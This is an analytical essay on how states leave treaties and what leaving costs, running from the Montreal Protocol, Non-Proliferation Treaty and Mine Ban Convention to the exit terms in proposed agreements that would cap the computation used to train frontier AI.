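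China and India had won a change to the treaty by staying out, as the industrial states later did over seabed mining. The parties wanted them to join because their future production could have cancelled out much of everyone else's effort. The parties also wrote the new funding into the treaty, so every developing country that qualified could receive it. Payment was still not certain, and Duval, writing in an environmental law journal, asked what poorer countries could do if richer ones failed to contribute.

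South Korea joined in 1992 for a different reason. The ban threatened its companies' exports of refrigerators and air-conditioned cars.

Every UN member state had joined the Montreal Protocol by September 2009, when East Timor ratified it. The Protocol now has 198 parties, including the EU. Compliance has been imperfect, since after 2012 scientists detected new emissions of a banned CFC and traced a large part of them to eastern China. Those emissions later fell.

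### Barrett's tipping argument

The economist Scott Barrett (2000) points out that nobody can make states join a treaty, and often nobody can make them comply. In his book *Environment and Statecraft*, he argues that the Montreal Protocol's trade ban changed the decision about joining. Once enough countries had joined, the rest did better by joining too.

Suppose there are ten identical countries. A country that cuts its CFC use pays 6, and its cut gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 2. If all ten cut, each gets 20 in benefits and pays 6, for a net gain of 14. But a country that stays out while the other nine cut gets 18 and pays nothing.

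If the treaty also bans trade between parties and non-parties, the payoff to countries on both sides falls by 1 for each trading partner they lose. The table shows the result for a country deciding whether to join.

| Other countries already in | Joins, no ban | Stays out, no ban | Joins, with ban | Stays out, with ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0 | −13 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | −4 | 3 |
| 6 | 8 | 12 | 5 | 6 |
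| 7 | 10 | 14 | 8 | 7 |
| 9 | 14 | 18 | 14 | 9 |

Without the ban, a country always does better by 4 if it stays out, so nobody joins. With the ban, staying out is still better while six or fewer others have joined. The tipping point is seven others, when joining becomes better and the remaining countries have a reason to follow.

The trade ban makes joining early even less attractive, because the first members lose trade with nearly everyone. A condition on entry into force solves this problem. If the treaty binds nobody until eight countries have ratified it, each can ratify without the risk of being stuck in a small group. The Protocol's two-thirds rule worked similarly.

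Outside money can lower the tipping point. If a fund pays half of a country's costs, the country gains by joining once six others have joined, instead of seven.

The ban also removes the reward for leaving. If one country left the full treaty, it would still gain from the other nine countries' cuts but lose its trade with them, ending with 9 instead of 14. Five countries that left together would do even worse, since each would get 10 from the remaining five countries' cuts and lose 5 in trade, ending with 5. A coalition could still threaten to leave, because the remaining countries would also suffer, but its members would have to be willing to accept losses themselves.

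These results depend on the parties enforcing the ban even when it reduces their own trade. The Protocol's parties had an extra reason to do so, because the ban kept foreign factories from taking business from their own. CFCs were also fairly easy to identify at the border. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warned that strong trade restrictions might lack credibility and legitimacy in a climate treaty. Almost everything a country makes involves some greenhouse gas emissions, so a comparable ban would cover far more trade.

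### Was it just that substitutes were cheap?

The main objection to Barrett's account is that countries gave up CFCs because doing so cost them little. The United States had already banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and it stood to profit from selling the replacements. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion over the long run. It expected benefits of more than $1.3 trillion even if the country acted alone, mostly from fewer deaths from skin cancer.

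In the worked example, cutting CFCs would then cost 1 instead of 6. Each country would gain from its own cut even if no other country joined, so the trade ban would be unnecessary.

This probably explains why the United States was willing to lead. It is less convincing for poorer countries, which in the late 1980s had less money for new equipment and expected their use of CFCs to grow. China and India would hardly have held out for a fund if substitutes had cost them nothing. The treaty also helped make substitutes cheaper, since companies had more reason to develop them once they knew their largest markets would close to CFCs.

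Universal membership is not very good evidence that the trade ban worked either. The United Nations' *Treaties Close to Achieving Universal Participation* (2025) lists 192 parties to the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which had no such ban. But most of those parties had no emission limits to meet, and the United States never joined. Under the Montreal Protocol, developing countries accepted limits too.

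Other environmental treaties restrict trade with non-parties, though not always with the same effect. Shepherd (2014), in *Accommodating the 800-Pound Gorilla*, notes that the rules in the Montreal Protocol, the endangered species convention and the Basel Convention on hazardous waste differ considerably in design and use. The Basel Convention lets its parties make separate agreements to trade waste with non-parties. The United States, which has never joined the convention, has used such agreements.

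The ban, the fund and cheap substitutes all seem to have helped the Protocol succeed, though no one can say exactly how much each contributed. The ban would probably have failed if replacing CFCs had been ruinously expensive. Without the ban, some exporting countries would have had reason to wait while others cut back.

### Denial in advance and punishment afterwards

A government considering staying outside the Montreal Protocol knew what it would lose and when. The parties did not need to agree on a penalty for each outsider, because the trade ban applied unless they decided that a non-party was already meeting the limits. An outsider could end its losses by joining or complying.

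In 2003, North Korea could not know what penalties, if any, it would face for leaving the NPT. Each new penalty needed a Security Council decision that China or Russia could block. By the time the Council agreed on severe sanctions, North Korea had nuclear weapons it could use to deter an attack and to bargain. To escape the sanctions, it would have had to give up those weapons, which was a much greater sacrifice than keeping a promise not to build them.

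Earlier penalties might not have been enough. A government that believes nuclear weapons protect it from invasion will accept greater losses to have them than any country would accept for cheaper refrigerators. North Korea also had its own uranium and a reactor it had built itself, so by 1993 suppliers could no longer deny it the means to make plutonium. They might still have denied it centrifuge technology, but only by controlling Khan's network as well as their own exports.

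Denying outsiders something they need therefore works best when they have not yet obtained it or learned to make it, and when every state that controls it is willing to withhold it. The parties to the Montreal Protocol controlled most of the world market for CFCs when their trade ban began. By the time North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the governments trying to restrain it had already lost control of what it needed.

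## When leaving has changed the terms, and what it has cost

Few treaties penalise outsiders as automatically as the Montreal Protocol did. A state that leaves a treaty more often loses its vote and damages its reputation, and it may or may not get new terms. The political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas have spent more than a decade collecting evidence on how such exits turn out.

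### The record since 1914

*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) reports that states withdrew from international organisations 387 times between 1914 and 2022. That is three or four withdrawals a year worldwide, and the rate has not risen recently. About half of the states that left later returned. On the political science website Good Authority, the two scholars add that 127 countries have left at least one organisation, but only 90 of the 534 organisations in the data have ever lost a member this way. They also judge there that the desire to negotiate some change motivated two-thirds of the withdrawals.

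States are most likely to leave when their preferences have moved away from the other members' or when their power is declining. A declining state has a reason to bargain now, because its threat to leave will be weaker later. But a state that disagrees with most other members will struggle to find partners for a joint exit, and most withdrawals involve one state with its own complaint.

By some calculations, states do not carry out about 90% of their threats to leave. A state may stay because the others gave it what it wanted, or because it was bluffing and they refused, so this figure does not show how often threats fail. It also seems to depend on how researchers count threats. Panke, Grundsfeld and Tverskoi (2025) found more than 120 threats to leave regional organisations since 1945 and over 50 exits. If each exit followed a recorded threat, states carried out roughly 40% of their threats,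 but the true share may be lower because some exits probably did not follow one.

Counts of withdrawals also leave out some of the most successful threats. The United States never left the Universal Postal Union, so its 2018 notice is not one of the 387 cases. Helfer also excluded notices that states revoked before they took effect, though he mentions one that worked. In 1965 the United States gave notice that it would leave the Warsaw Convention, which capped airlines' liability for a passenger's death or injury on an international flight at about $8,300. Airlines flying to and from the United States agreed to raise the cap to $75,000, and the US government withdrew its notice just before it was due to take effect in May 1966.

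Helfer's count covers treaties both with and without an organisation. He counts 1,547 exits and 32,021 ratifications, so states joined multilateral treaties about 21 times for every time they left one. Only 191 of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945 had ever lost a party. He infers that a few treaties turned out badly for many members, who then left in groups. The inference is reasonable but a little loose, because some of the 1,547 exits were from treaties made before 1945.

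*Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, a wider search of the UN's treaty archive, identifies more than 4,800 withdrawals between 1919 and 2019. States left economic, labour and environmental treaties more often than security treaties. The countries most prone to leaving were often strong supporters of international cooperation, such as Canada, Sweden and the Netherlands, so a record of exits doesn't necessarily mean a government is hostile to treaties.

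The findings on organisations may not apply to treaties in general. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas include only organisations with at least three member states, a founding treaty and an independent secretariat. The Universal Postal Union and the International Criminal Court qualify, but arms control agreements such as New START, between the United States and Russia, do not. Members can change an organisation's budget, staff and policies without amending its founding treaty. The remaining parties to a treaty without these have fewer small concessions to offer.

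### When threats bring reform

States usually try to leave only after debate, voting and private deals have failed, according to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025) in *Exit from International Organizations*. They describe exit as brinkmanship, meant to convince the other members that losing a state would be worse for them than changing the rules. They studied when this works in a 2023 article on withdrawal threats, which their 2026 brief cites to conclude that the conditions are "quite nuanced". Other members also stop believing a state that threatens to leave too often.

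Their examples mostly involve limited changes. In 2018 President Trump threatened to take the United States out of NATO, the Western military alliance, over how members shared its costs. The other members sped up their plans to spend 2% of national income on defence, a target they had accepted in 2014. As with the postal rates, the threat seems to have hastened a change already under way.

In 1959, several whaling countries simultaneously threatened to leave the International Whaling Commission over a dispute about quotas. The Commission adjusted its policies, which persuaded the United Kingdom and Japan to stay, but not the Netherlands. The Netherlands left, returned in 1962 after further reforms, left again in 1970 and returned in 1977.

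Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas conclude that exit alone rarely produces deep change. The United States returned to UNESCO in 2003 after the organisation had cut its budget and changed how it hired staff. It left again in 2018, came back in 2023, and then announced a third departure for the end of 2026. The later exits suggest that the first did not secure the changes Washington wanted, although American governments' aims also changed.

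Reform after an exit can even go against the wishes of the state that left. Panke and colleagues found that regional organisations often responded to threats and exits by becoming stronger, depending on how power and preferences were distributed among the members. A government that leaves because an organisation has too much authority is unlikely to welcome that result. Something similar may have happened at the World Health Organization. After the United States announced its exit and stopped taking part in talks on a pandemic agreement, the other members adopted one in May 2025. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suspect that they might not have done so if American negotiators had taken part.

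### What leaving costs

The clearest costs are to a state's reputation. *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) finds that after a withdrawal, analysts tend to rate the country as a greater political risk and investors have less confidence in it. The country is also less likely to win a temporary seat on the UN Security Council, and other states sign fewer treaties with it, as Schmidt also found. These are averages, and the damage varies with the prior reputations of the state and the organisation. Some of it may have other causes, since a government in political turmoil might both leave organisations and frighten investors.

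Material losses are smaller. The two scholars studied economic organisations and found that states that left lost little on average. They had expected this because states choose which ones to leave, can often replace what they lose, and sometimes gain from leaving.

The first of these reasons makes the average a poor guide to what other states would lose by leaving. Suppose five members of an organisation would lose 2 each by leaving and the other five would lose 20 each. If only the first five ever leave, the average measured loss is 2, while the average for all ten members would be 11. A coalition organiser who relied on the measured average would tell the second five to expect a loss of 2 each, when they would actually lose 20.

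States can replace a treaty most easily when other treaties overlap with it. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, cite research showing that states that ended investment treaties kept most of the same legal protections through other agreements. They also cite a finding that leaving an economic organisation makes a country less likely to conclude a bilateral trade agreement the following year.

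Deliberate punishment is less common than these indirect consequences. Withdrawal under a treaty's own rules is lawful, so the law on breaches gives the remaining parties no right to retaliate. Helfer adds that each remaining party would rather let another state bear the expense of sanctions, and that many want to remain free to leave without penalty themselves. American law, for example, allowed trade sanctions against countries that ignored the whaling rules, including countries outside the whaling convention. Whaling states had left or threatened to leave more than a dozen times. Yet studies available to Helfer in 2005 found that the United States had never imposed those sanctions on any of them, partly because it had larger interests at stake with Japan and Russia.

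### What happens to the organisation

Evidence from past withdrawals gives the remaining members little reason to give way to a departing coalition for fear that the organisation will collapse. In their 2024 article, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas followed 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014, with an extension to 2020. They found that withdrawals in general did not raise the risk that an organisation would stop operating, and that even the departure of a larger group was not strongly linked to its end.

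Organisations do sometimes end after members leave. The League of Nations had 58 members at its height and 23 when it dissolved in 1946, and the African and Malagasy Coffee Organization collapsed in 2007 after its leading states left. The study found that the departure of founding members raised the risk of dissolution, but that the departure of economically powerful members was linked to survival, apparently because the organisation reformed, the powerful state returned, or the remaining members worked together better without it.

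The finding on groups is not very secure. The study treats a statistically insignificant result as support for the view that withdrawals do not endanger organisations, but large joint exits are rare, so the data may contain too few cases to detect an effect. The study also measures only whether an organisation survives. In Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2026), an interview about their book, the two scholars say they would have liked to examine how organisations adapt to exits but lacked the time and space.

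One state's departure sometimes leads others to follow. After the United Kingdom left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight more states left over the next five years: Lithuania, New Zealand, France, Portugal, Belgium, Denmark, Greece and Slovakia. But the French research institute IDDRI noted in its review of the American withdrawals that no country had yet followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement. Even the nine departures from the development organization were spread over several years, so the other members never had to choose between making a concession and losing all nine at once.

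### Five states leave the Mine Ban Convention

In the clearest recent joint exit, the states did not demand new terms. The 1997 Mine Ban Convention forbids its parties to use, produce, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving it, citing the growing military threat from Russia and Belarus. Two weeks later Finland announced that it also planned to leave. All five countries border Russia, which never joined the Convention and has used mines extensively in Ukraine.

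The three Baltic states gave notice together on 27 June 2025 and left on 27 December. Finland left on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in.

The remaining parties had almost nothing to offer. The Convention prohibits reservations, so the five could not leave and return with an exemption as Bolivia had. An amendment allowing some parties to lay mines would have undone the treaty's central rule. The threat that worried the five came from a country outside the Convention, and no change to the text would have removed it. As Helfer notes, a withdrawing state must fully explain its reasons, but the other parties cannot reject the explanation.

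The group held together far better than the African members of the International Criminal Court. Its members belonged to the same military alliance and feared the same neighbour, and all five parliaments approved the exit by large majorities. The notice period was only six months, which left little time for an election or a court ruling to reverse the decision. Each state could also get what it wanted alone. If Poland had changed its mind, Finland would still have been free to lay mines. A group that wants new terms is more fragile, because if one member backs out, the threat the others depend on can weaken.

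Under Article 20, a state at war when its notice period ends cannot leave until the war is over. Ukraine was already at war and in July 2025 announced that it was suspending the Convention instead, a step its text does not provide for.

It is too early to measure how much leaving has harmed the five states. Humanitarian organisations and several governments criticised them, but their allies had little reason to punish them. The withdrawals may do more harm to the Convention if other states that feel threatened also leave.

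### The cases compared

The table covers exits, serious threats to leave and two cases where states won changes by refusing to join. "Release only" means release without new terms. The table omits the cannabis coalition because it has never formed.

| States and treaty | Their weight | What they wanted | Result | Time taken | Main cost to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Warsaw Convention, 1965 | Major air travel market | Higher payments to passengers | Concession outside the text | 6 months | Little visible |
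| Industrial states, seabed mining, 1982 (stayed out) | Money and technology | New mining rules | Amendment in effect | 12 years | Small, as mining was still distant |
| United States, UNESCO, 1984 | Large contributor | New policies and management | Concession outside the text | 19 years | No vote while outside |
| China and India, Montreal Protocol, 1987 (stayed out) | Large future CFC production | Money for substitutes | Amendment | 3 years | Risk of lost trade |
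| United States and European Community, GATT, 1991 | Two largest markets | One package binding all members | Replacement | About 4 years | Later deadlock under the consensus rule |
| Iceland, whaling convention, 1992 | One whaling state | Exemption from the moratorium | Exemption | 10 years | No vote while outside |
| North Korea, NPT, 1993 | Possible nuclear weapons | Security assurances and an end to inspection demands | Concession outside the text | 19 months | Frozen reactors |
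| Trinidad and Tobago, complaints protocol, 1998 | One state | Exemption for death penalty cases | Release only | 2 years | Lost the exemption it sought |
| North Korea, NPT, 2003 | Possible nuclear weapons | Release | Release only | One day, by its own count | Contributed to later UN sanctions |
| Bolivia, drug convention, 2011 | One coca producer | Exemption for traditional coca use | Exemption | 18 months | 13 months outside |
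| African members, ICC, 2013 (threat) | 34 of 122 members | Immunity for serving leaders | Concession outside the text | Under 7 weeks | None visible |
| South Africa and the Gambia, ICC, 2016 | 2 of 124 members | Release | No change, both stayed | 3 to 5 months | Abandoned withdrawals |
| Burundi, ICC, 2016 | 1 of 124 members | Release | Release only | 1 year | Court kept jurisdiction over earlier crimes |
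| United States, postal union, 2018 | Huge mail market | Its own delivery rates | Amendment | 11 months | Dearer outgoing mail |
| European states, Energy Charter Treaty, 2022 | Most votes, through the EU | Release, and for some stricter climate terms | Release only | 1 year each | 20 more years of claims |
| Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger, ICC, 2025 | 3 of 125 members | Release | Release only, due June 2027 | 1 year from notice | Court can pursue some earlier crimes |
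| Five states bordering Russia, Mine Ban Convention, 2025 | 5 of about 165 parties | Release | Release only | 6 months each | Criticism |

The terms changed for all parties in four of these seventeen cases. In two of the four, the states had never joined the treaty. In the other two, the United States made the threat, once alone and once with the European Community. None of the cases shows a group of only small or medium-sized states rewriting a treaty by leaving it.

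The table cannot show how often exit works in general. Scholars and journalists write more about large states and dramatic results than about minor threats that everyone ignored, so successes are probably overrepresented. Even so, most of the successes are exemptions or side deals.

### When a threat should work

A threat to leave a treaty gives a group of states leverage under two conditions. The group's members must be better off outside the treaty than under the old terms, or the other parties can ignore the threat. Enough of those other parties must also prefer the new terms to continuing without the group.

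An example with invented numbers shows how the second condition works. Suppose a treaty with 100 parties limits some activity. Each party outside the group gains 1 for every 1% of the activity that the treaty covers, so full coverage is worth 100 to it. The group demands new terms that would reduce each other party's gain by 15. If the others accept, they each keep 85. If they refuse, they lose the gain from the group's share of the activity.

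| Group threatening to leave | Share of the activity | Others' gain if they accept | Others' gain if they refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 small states | 6% | 85 | 94 |
| 2 large states | 40% | 85 | 60 |

The other members should let the thirty small states leave but give in to the two large ones. Their choice should depend on the group's combined share, not the number of states in it, because losing a group with more than 15% would hurt them more than the concession.

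The first condition is that the leavers would do better outside the treaty than under its old terms. Suppose each large state gets 40 under the old terms and 55 under the new ones. Outside the treaty it would get 48, minus 5 for damage to its reputation and trade, which leaves 43. That is more than 40, so it would leave if the others refused the new terms. If the damage were 10, it would get only 38, and the others could safely refuse. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) uses the same idea in a formal model, where a country leaves an agreement only if its gain exceeds the resulting loss of money or reputation.

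The large states must also prefer the new terms to leaving, as they do here, since 55 is more than 43. If they would leave whatever the others offered, a concession would not keep them in the treaty. The five states that left the Mine Ban Convention were in roughly that position.

Governments can only estimate these numbers, and each has a reason to exaggerate how well it would do outside the treaty. A formal notice of withdrawal helps because its deadline tests whether a government will actually leave.

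#### The vote that leavers give up

A group that leaves also loses its votes on any amendment. Suppose amending the treaty takes a two-thirds majority, which is 67 votes while all 100 states are members. The thirty small states need 37 supporters among the other seventy if they stay, and 47 if they leave.

For the two large states, the number rises only from 65 to 66. A group that is strong because it has many members therefore gives up much more by leaving than one that is strong because it accounts for a large share of the activity. Both kinds of group keep their votes until the notice period ends.

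The remaining parties will not all see the demand the same way. Suppose the new terms would cost each of forty parties 50 instead of 15. Each of the forty would have 60 without the two large states but only 50 under the new terms, so they vote no. The other 58 and the two large states have 60 votes, seven too few. If the group cuts the cost to 30 for ten of the forty, those ten would have 70 by accepting, so they switch sides and the change passes with 70 votes. The postal compromise similarly protected countries that sent little mail.

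#### Holding a group together

A group of smaller states can reach the necessary share by adding members. Eight states with 2% of the activity each have 16% together. If all eight leave, the others are left with 84, so they should accept the new terms and keep 85. But if one of the eight drops out of the group, the others keep 86 by refusing, so the threat fails.

Suppose each of the eight is 90% likely to go through with the exit, and each decides independently. The chance that all eight leave is only 43%. Two more members of the same size would raise the chance that at least eight leave to 93%, but the group must find them, and each may want something different. A single state with 16% of the activity avoids this problem.

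The assumption of independence is generous in some cases. An election or court ruling usually affects one country, as in the Gambia and South Africa, but a powerful opponent can pressure all members at once. The other parties can also offer one member a private concession, which would mean giving up less than if they changed the terms for everyone.

Members have a reason to hold back even if nobody pressures them. If the new terms will apply to every party, a state can benefit from them without giving notice of withdrawal, so each would rather let the others take the risk. Helfer describes a similar problem with sanctions, where every state hopes that another will take on the burden of punishing the state that left.

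### A case that fits badly

Bolivia's exit from the drug convention is hard to explain in this way, because the country got its exemption even though its absence would have done the other parties little practical harm.

The exemption may also have done the other parties little harm. If Bolivia's absence would have harmed each of them twice as much, accepting the exemption was the better choice. But this does not explain why Bolivia's amendment had failed less than two years earlier, when about as many states objected.

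The voting rules explain more, because the same preferences can produce different results under different rules. Suppose that 15 of the 183 other parties oppose the exemption, 20 support it and 148 don't care enough to act. If a third of the parties must object to stop it, 61 objections are needed, and Bolivia wins easily. If a single objection is enough, Bolivia loses. If two-thirds must approve, Bolivia also loses, because it needs 122 votes and has only 20.

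The condition therefore works best when the remaining parties care enough about the outcome to act, as they did over mail and trade.

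## What proposed AI training agreements say about leaving

As of early December 2026, no binding international agreement limits the training of frontier AI. Researchers have drafted exit terms for one, but they disagree about how hard it should be to leave.

### Where governments stand

The United States and China, where most frontier AI is developed, agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI risks and set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House promising the next exchange by November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected presidents Trump and Xi to advance the dialogue at their meeting in Shenzhen. He also expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*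 (2026).

The presidents met on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor this. It is unclear whether the meeting counted as the promised exchange. Neither side announced a limit on training.

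Other steps are even weaker. In July, AI company employees published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. In September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord, which Silva (2026) describes in *Superintelligence Accord* as a one-page voluntary pledge.

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 group of large economies to adopt an AI accord in Manchester in 2027. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reports that the plan is only a proposal and would not halt AI development. *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, enikos.gr's summary of a Politico article, says the accord would need American and Chinese approval. That approval may be hard to get, since *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reported that Washington would urge G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies.

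### A ceiling on computation

Training an AI model takes a very large number of simple calculations, called floating-point operations (FLOP). More computation tends to produce a more capable model, and the largest training runs need thousands of specialised chips. A treaty could therefore limit the FLOP used in training and check compliance by tracking the chips.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a full draft treaty in November 2025. It is the work of Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They define superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Their draft sorts training runs by size:

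- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is prohibited.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, it needs approval and monitoring.
- Below 10²² FLOP, it is unrestricted.

The ceiling is low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times as much computation as the draft would allow.

Any group of chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, sixteen of them would take about 15 days to reach 10²² FLOP and four years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a small hidden cluster could therefore avoid the approval rule, but could not easily carry out a prohibited run.

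Governments would look for existing chips using intelligence, sales records and data on electricity use. They would track new chips from the factory, and inspectors would have access to the monitored data centres. If the treaty's governing council approved an inspection of a suspected site elsewhere, the host country would have to open it within 24 hours.

The ceiling would also need to fall over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in two years a training run at the ceiling could produce a model that would take 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train today. The draft restricts research on training methods to slow this decline, and it lets the treaty's officials lower the ceiling. A state that joined would therefore accept a limit that could later become much stricter.

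### Who could change the terms

In the MIRI draft, an Executive Council governs the treaty. Its first members are the United States and China, and it decides by consensus. An amendment takes effect for every party once the Council agrees on it. Other parties can recommend amendments, but the Council does not have to adopt them.

The treaty allows quicker changes to the ceiling. The director-general, who heads the treaty's technical body, can change it immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change lasts only thirty days unless the Council approves it. For example, if the director-general lowers the ceiling from 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²³ FLOP on 1 March and either the United States or China refuses to approve the change, the ceiling returns to 10²⁴ at the end of the month.

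A different version of the revision clause, *Article XIV*, appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about the dangers of superintelligence. Any party can propose an amendment, but a third of the parties must support considering it and all must accept it. If the Council recommends the amendment, it passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days. A single party could therefore defeat a proposal, and Bolivia's coca amendment failed under a similar rule. Technical changes, including changes to the ceiling, would need only a majority of the Council.

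Most members would have little power to relax the treaty under either version. In the first, they have no vote on amendments. In the second, any state that likes the current terms can veto a change. Members that grew unhappy with the treaty would soon have to consider leaving.

### Leaving under the MIRI draft

The draft has no end date. A party may leave if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, the same grounds as in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but it does not have to say what those events are. It must give twelve months' notice.

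During those twelve months, the withdrawing state must cooperate with inspectors until they can certify that it won't be able to train or run dangerous AI after it leaves. It must send all its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to a place the Council approves, or permanently disable them. The website's *Article XV* has the same terms under a different supervising body.

Suppose a country outside the Council has chips equal to 24,000 H100s, worth about $750 million at the 2025 price. The draft sets no timetable within the year, so the timetable below is invented. The last column shows how long the remaining chips, running at half speed, would take to reach the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP.

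| Month | What happens | Chips left at the end | Time to reach the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The government gives notice and remains bound by every limit | 24,000 | 1 day |
| 2–3 | Inspectors check its chips against their records and agree on a removal plan | 24,000 | 1 day |
| 4–6 | It ships 3,000 chips a month to an approved country | 15,000 | 1.6 days |
| 7–9 | It destroys 3,000 chips a month | 6,000 | 3.9 days |
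| 10–11 | It destroys the rest and disables its chipmaking equipment | 0 | None left |
| 12 | Inspectors make a final search and certify the result, and the exit takes effect | 0 | None left |

The last column helps explain why the proposal calls for removing the chips before the state leaves. Even with three-quarters of them gone, the country could exceed the ceiling within four days of its exit. The ceiling is set cautiously low, so exceeding it does not mean the country could build a superintelligence in that time. A training run a thousand times larger than the ceiling would take all 24,000 chips about two years and eight months.

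Under the general law of treaties, the government could cancel its notice at any time during the year. If it did so in month 7, it could stay in the treaty and ask for its 9,000 exported chips back. By month 10 it would also have destroyed another 9,000, which it could not recover. When the United States gave notice to the postal union, it could negotiate for a year and lose little. Here the government would lose more each month it waited, although it could try to keep its bargaining position by delaying the removal of its chips for as long as inspectors allowed.

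After withdrawing, the country could not buy replacements from the treaty's members. Members could also still take what the draft calls Protective Actions against it. If they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence, they could respond with sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go beyond the withdrawal clauses they could readily find in existing treaties. They fear that if one country left to race towards superintelligence, others would follow. They also point to North Korea, which left the NPT and kept building weapons despite sanctions. France's proposal for states leaving the NPT would have taken back only what other countries had supplied, whereas the MIRI draft would also take chips the state had made itself.

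The terms would be much harder to apply to the United States or China. The exit clause does not suspend a leaving state's seat on the Council, which must agree on where the chips may go and on any inspection of a suspected site. Either country, while leaving, could block both until its last day as a party. The other could still act alone, because the draft lets each country run its own verification and allows Protective Actions without the Council's prior approval, but the surrender of chips would then depend on a confrontation between two nuclear powers.

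### A four-month notice and a fixed term

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) proposes a similar limit that would be much easier to leave. A state could still leave only because of extraordinary events, but it would need to give just four months' notice and could keep its chips.

The notice period comes from a scenario in which the NATO countries and China have signed the agreement but some countries have not. One of those countries, previously far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre. Finke wants the members to be able to leave in time to stay ahead of that country.

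The fastest data centre of this kind so far took about four months to build, and the fastest planned gigawatt data centre, which is much larger, would take twelve. Finke uses the four-month figure. A member that gave notice the day construction began would be free to exceed the limit when the data centre opened. If the agreement required twelve months' notice, the member would still be bound for eight months after the opening.

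The calculation assumes that the member notices the construction immediately. If the member took two months to find out, it would still be bound for two months after the data centre opened. Faster construction would also make a four-month notice period too long. But if members could reliably track chips and stop outsiders from acquiring them, they would have less need for a quick exit. Four months is fairly short for a treaty. It falls at the 28th percentile in a sample of 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied, so roughly seven in ten had longer notice periods.

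Finke would omit a withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically develop frontier AI. Finke cites the disputes over withdrawals from the NPT and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships. The naval treaty is an odd example, because it allowed any party to end it after about fourteen years with two years' notice, and Japan did so.

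The agreement would also have a fixed term. In its first five years, a new organisation would work out the conditions under which governments could safely raise the limit. These conditions would have to deal with AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

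Finke's proposal is modeled on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose parties committed to research before they agreed on binding cuts in the Montreal Protocol. In Finke's version, the limits would apply from the start, and only the conditions for lifting them would be set later.

Finke discusses letting a council of experts decide when to relax the limit. The council might judge the danger more accurately, but governments would give up control over a decision that matters greatly to them. Finke therefore has the organisation propose conditions and the parties approve them. A state that wanted looser terms might then not need to withdraw, because it could wait until the fifth year and refuse to support an extension unless the others gave way. Finke suggests that moving to the next phase might require the agreement of only some parties, which would weaken this threat if the state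 was not one of them.

### A treaty that pauses only dangerous projects

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a conditional AI safety treaty. Developers could train models with more than a certain amount of computation only under strict oversight. A network of national AI safety institutes would audit the models and the companies, and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

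Their review covers risk thresholds, regulation, types of agreement, and how to audit and verify compliance, but not withdrawal. If governments adopted an AI training treaty without an exit clause, the default rule in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties would apply. A state with a right to leave under that rule would have to give at least twelve months' notice but would not have to surrender any chips.

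This treaty would usually burden its members less than MIRI's, because companies could keep training large models, and that might make it easier to join. But a member would have the strongest reason to leave when the institutes paused one of its projects, which is also when the other members would most want it to stay. Twelve months' notice would delay the project, but a state that kept its chips and partly trained model could resume it after leaving.

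Scholefield and colleagues also found little agreement on how much computation should trigger oversight. The thresholds in the proposals they reviewed range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. Some researchers want to revise the threshold as often as every couple of months, so a government could support the treaty when it joined and strongly object to its terms a year later.

### Should leaving be costly?

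MIRI's terms would probably keep more member states in the treaty, but they might also deter more states from joining. Two examples with invented numbers illustrate both effects.

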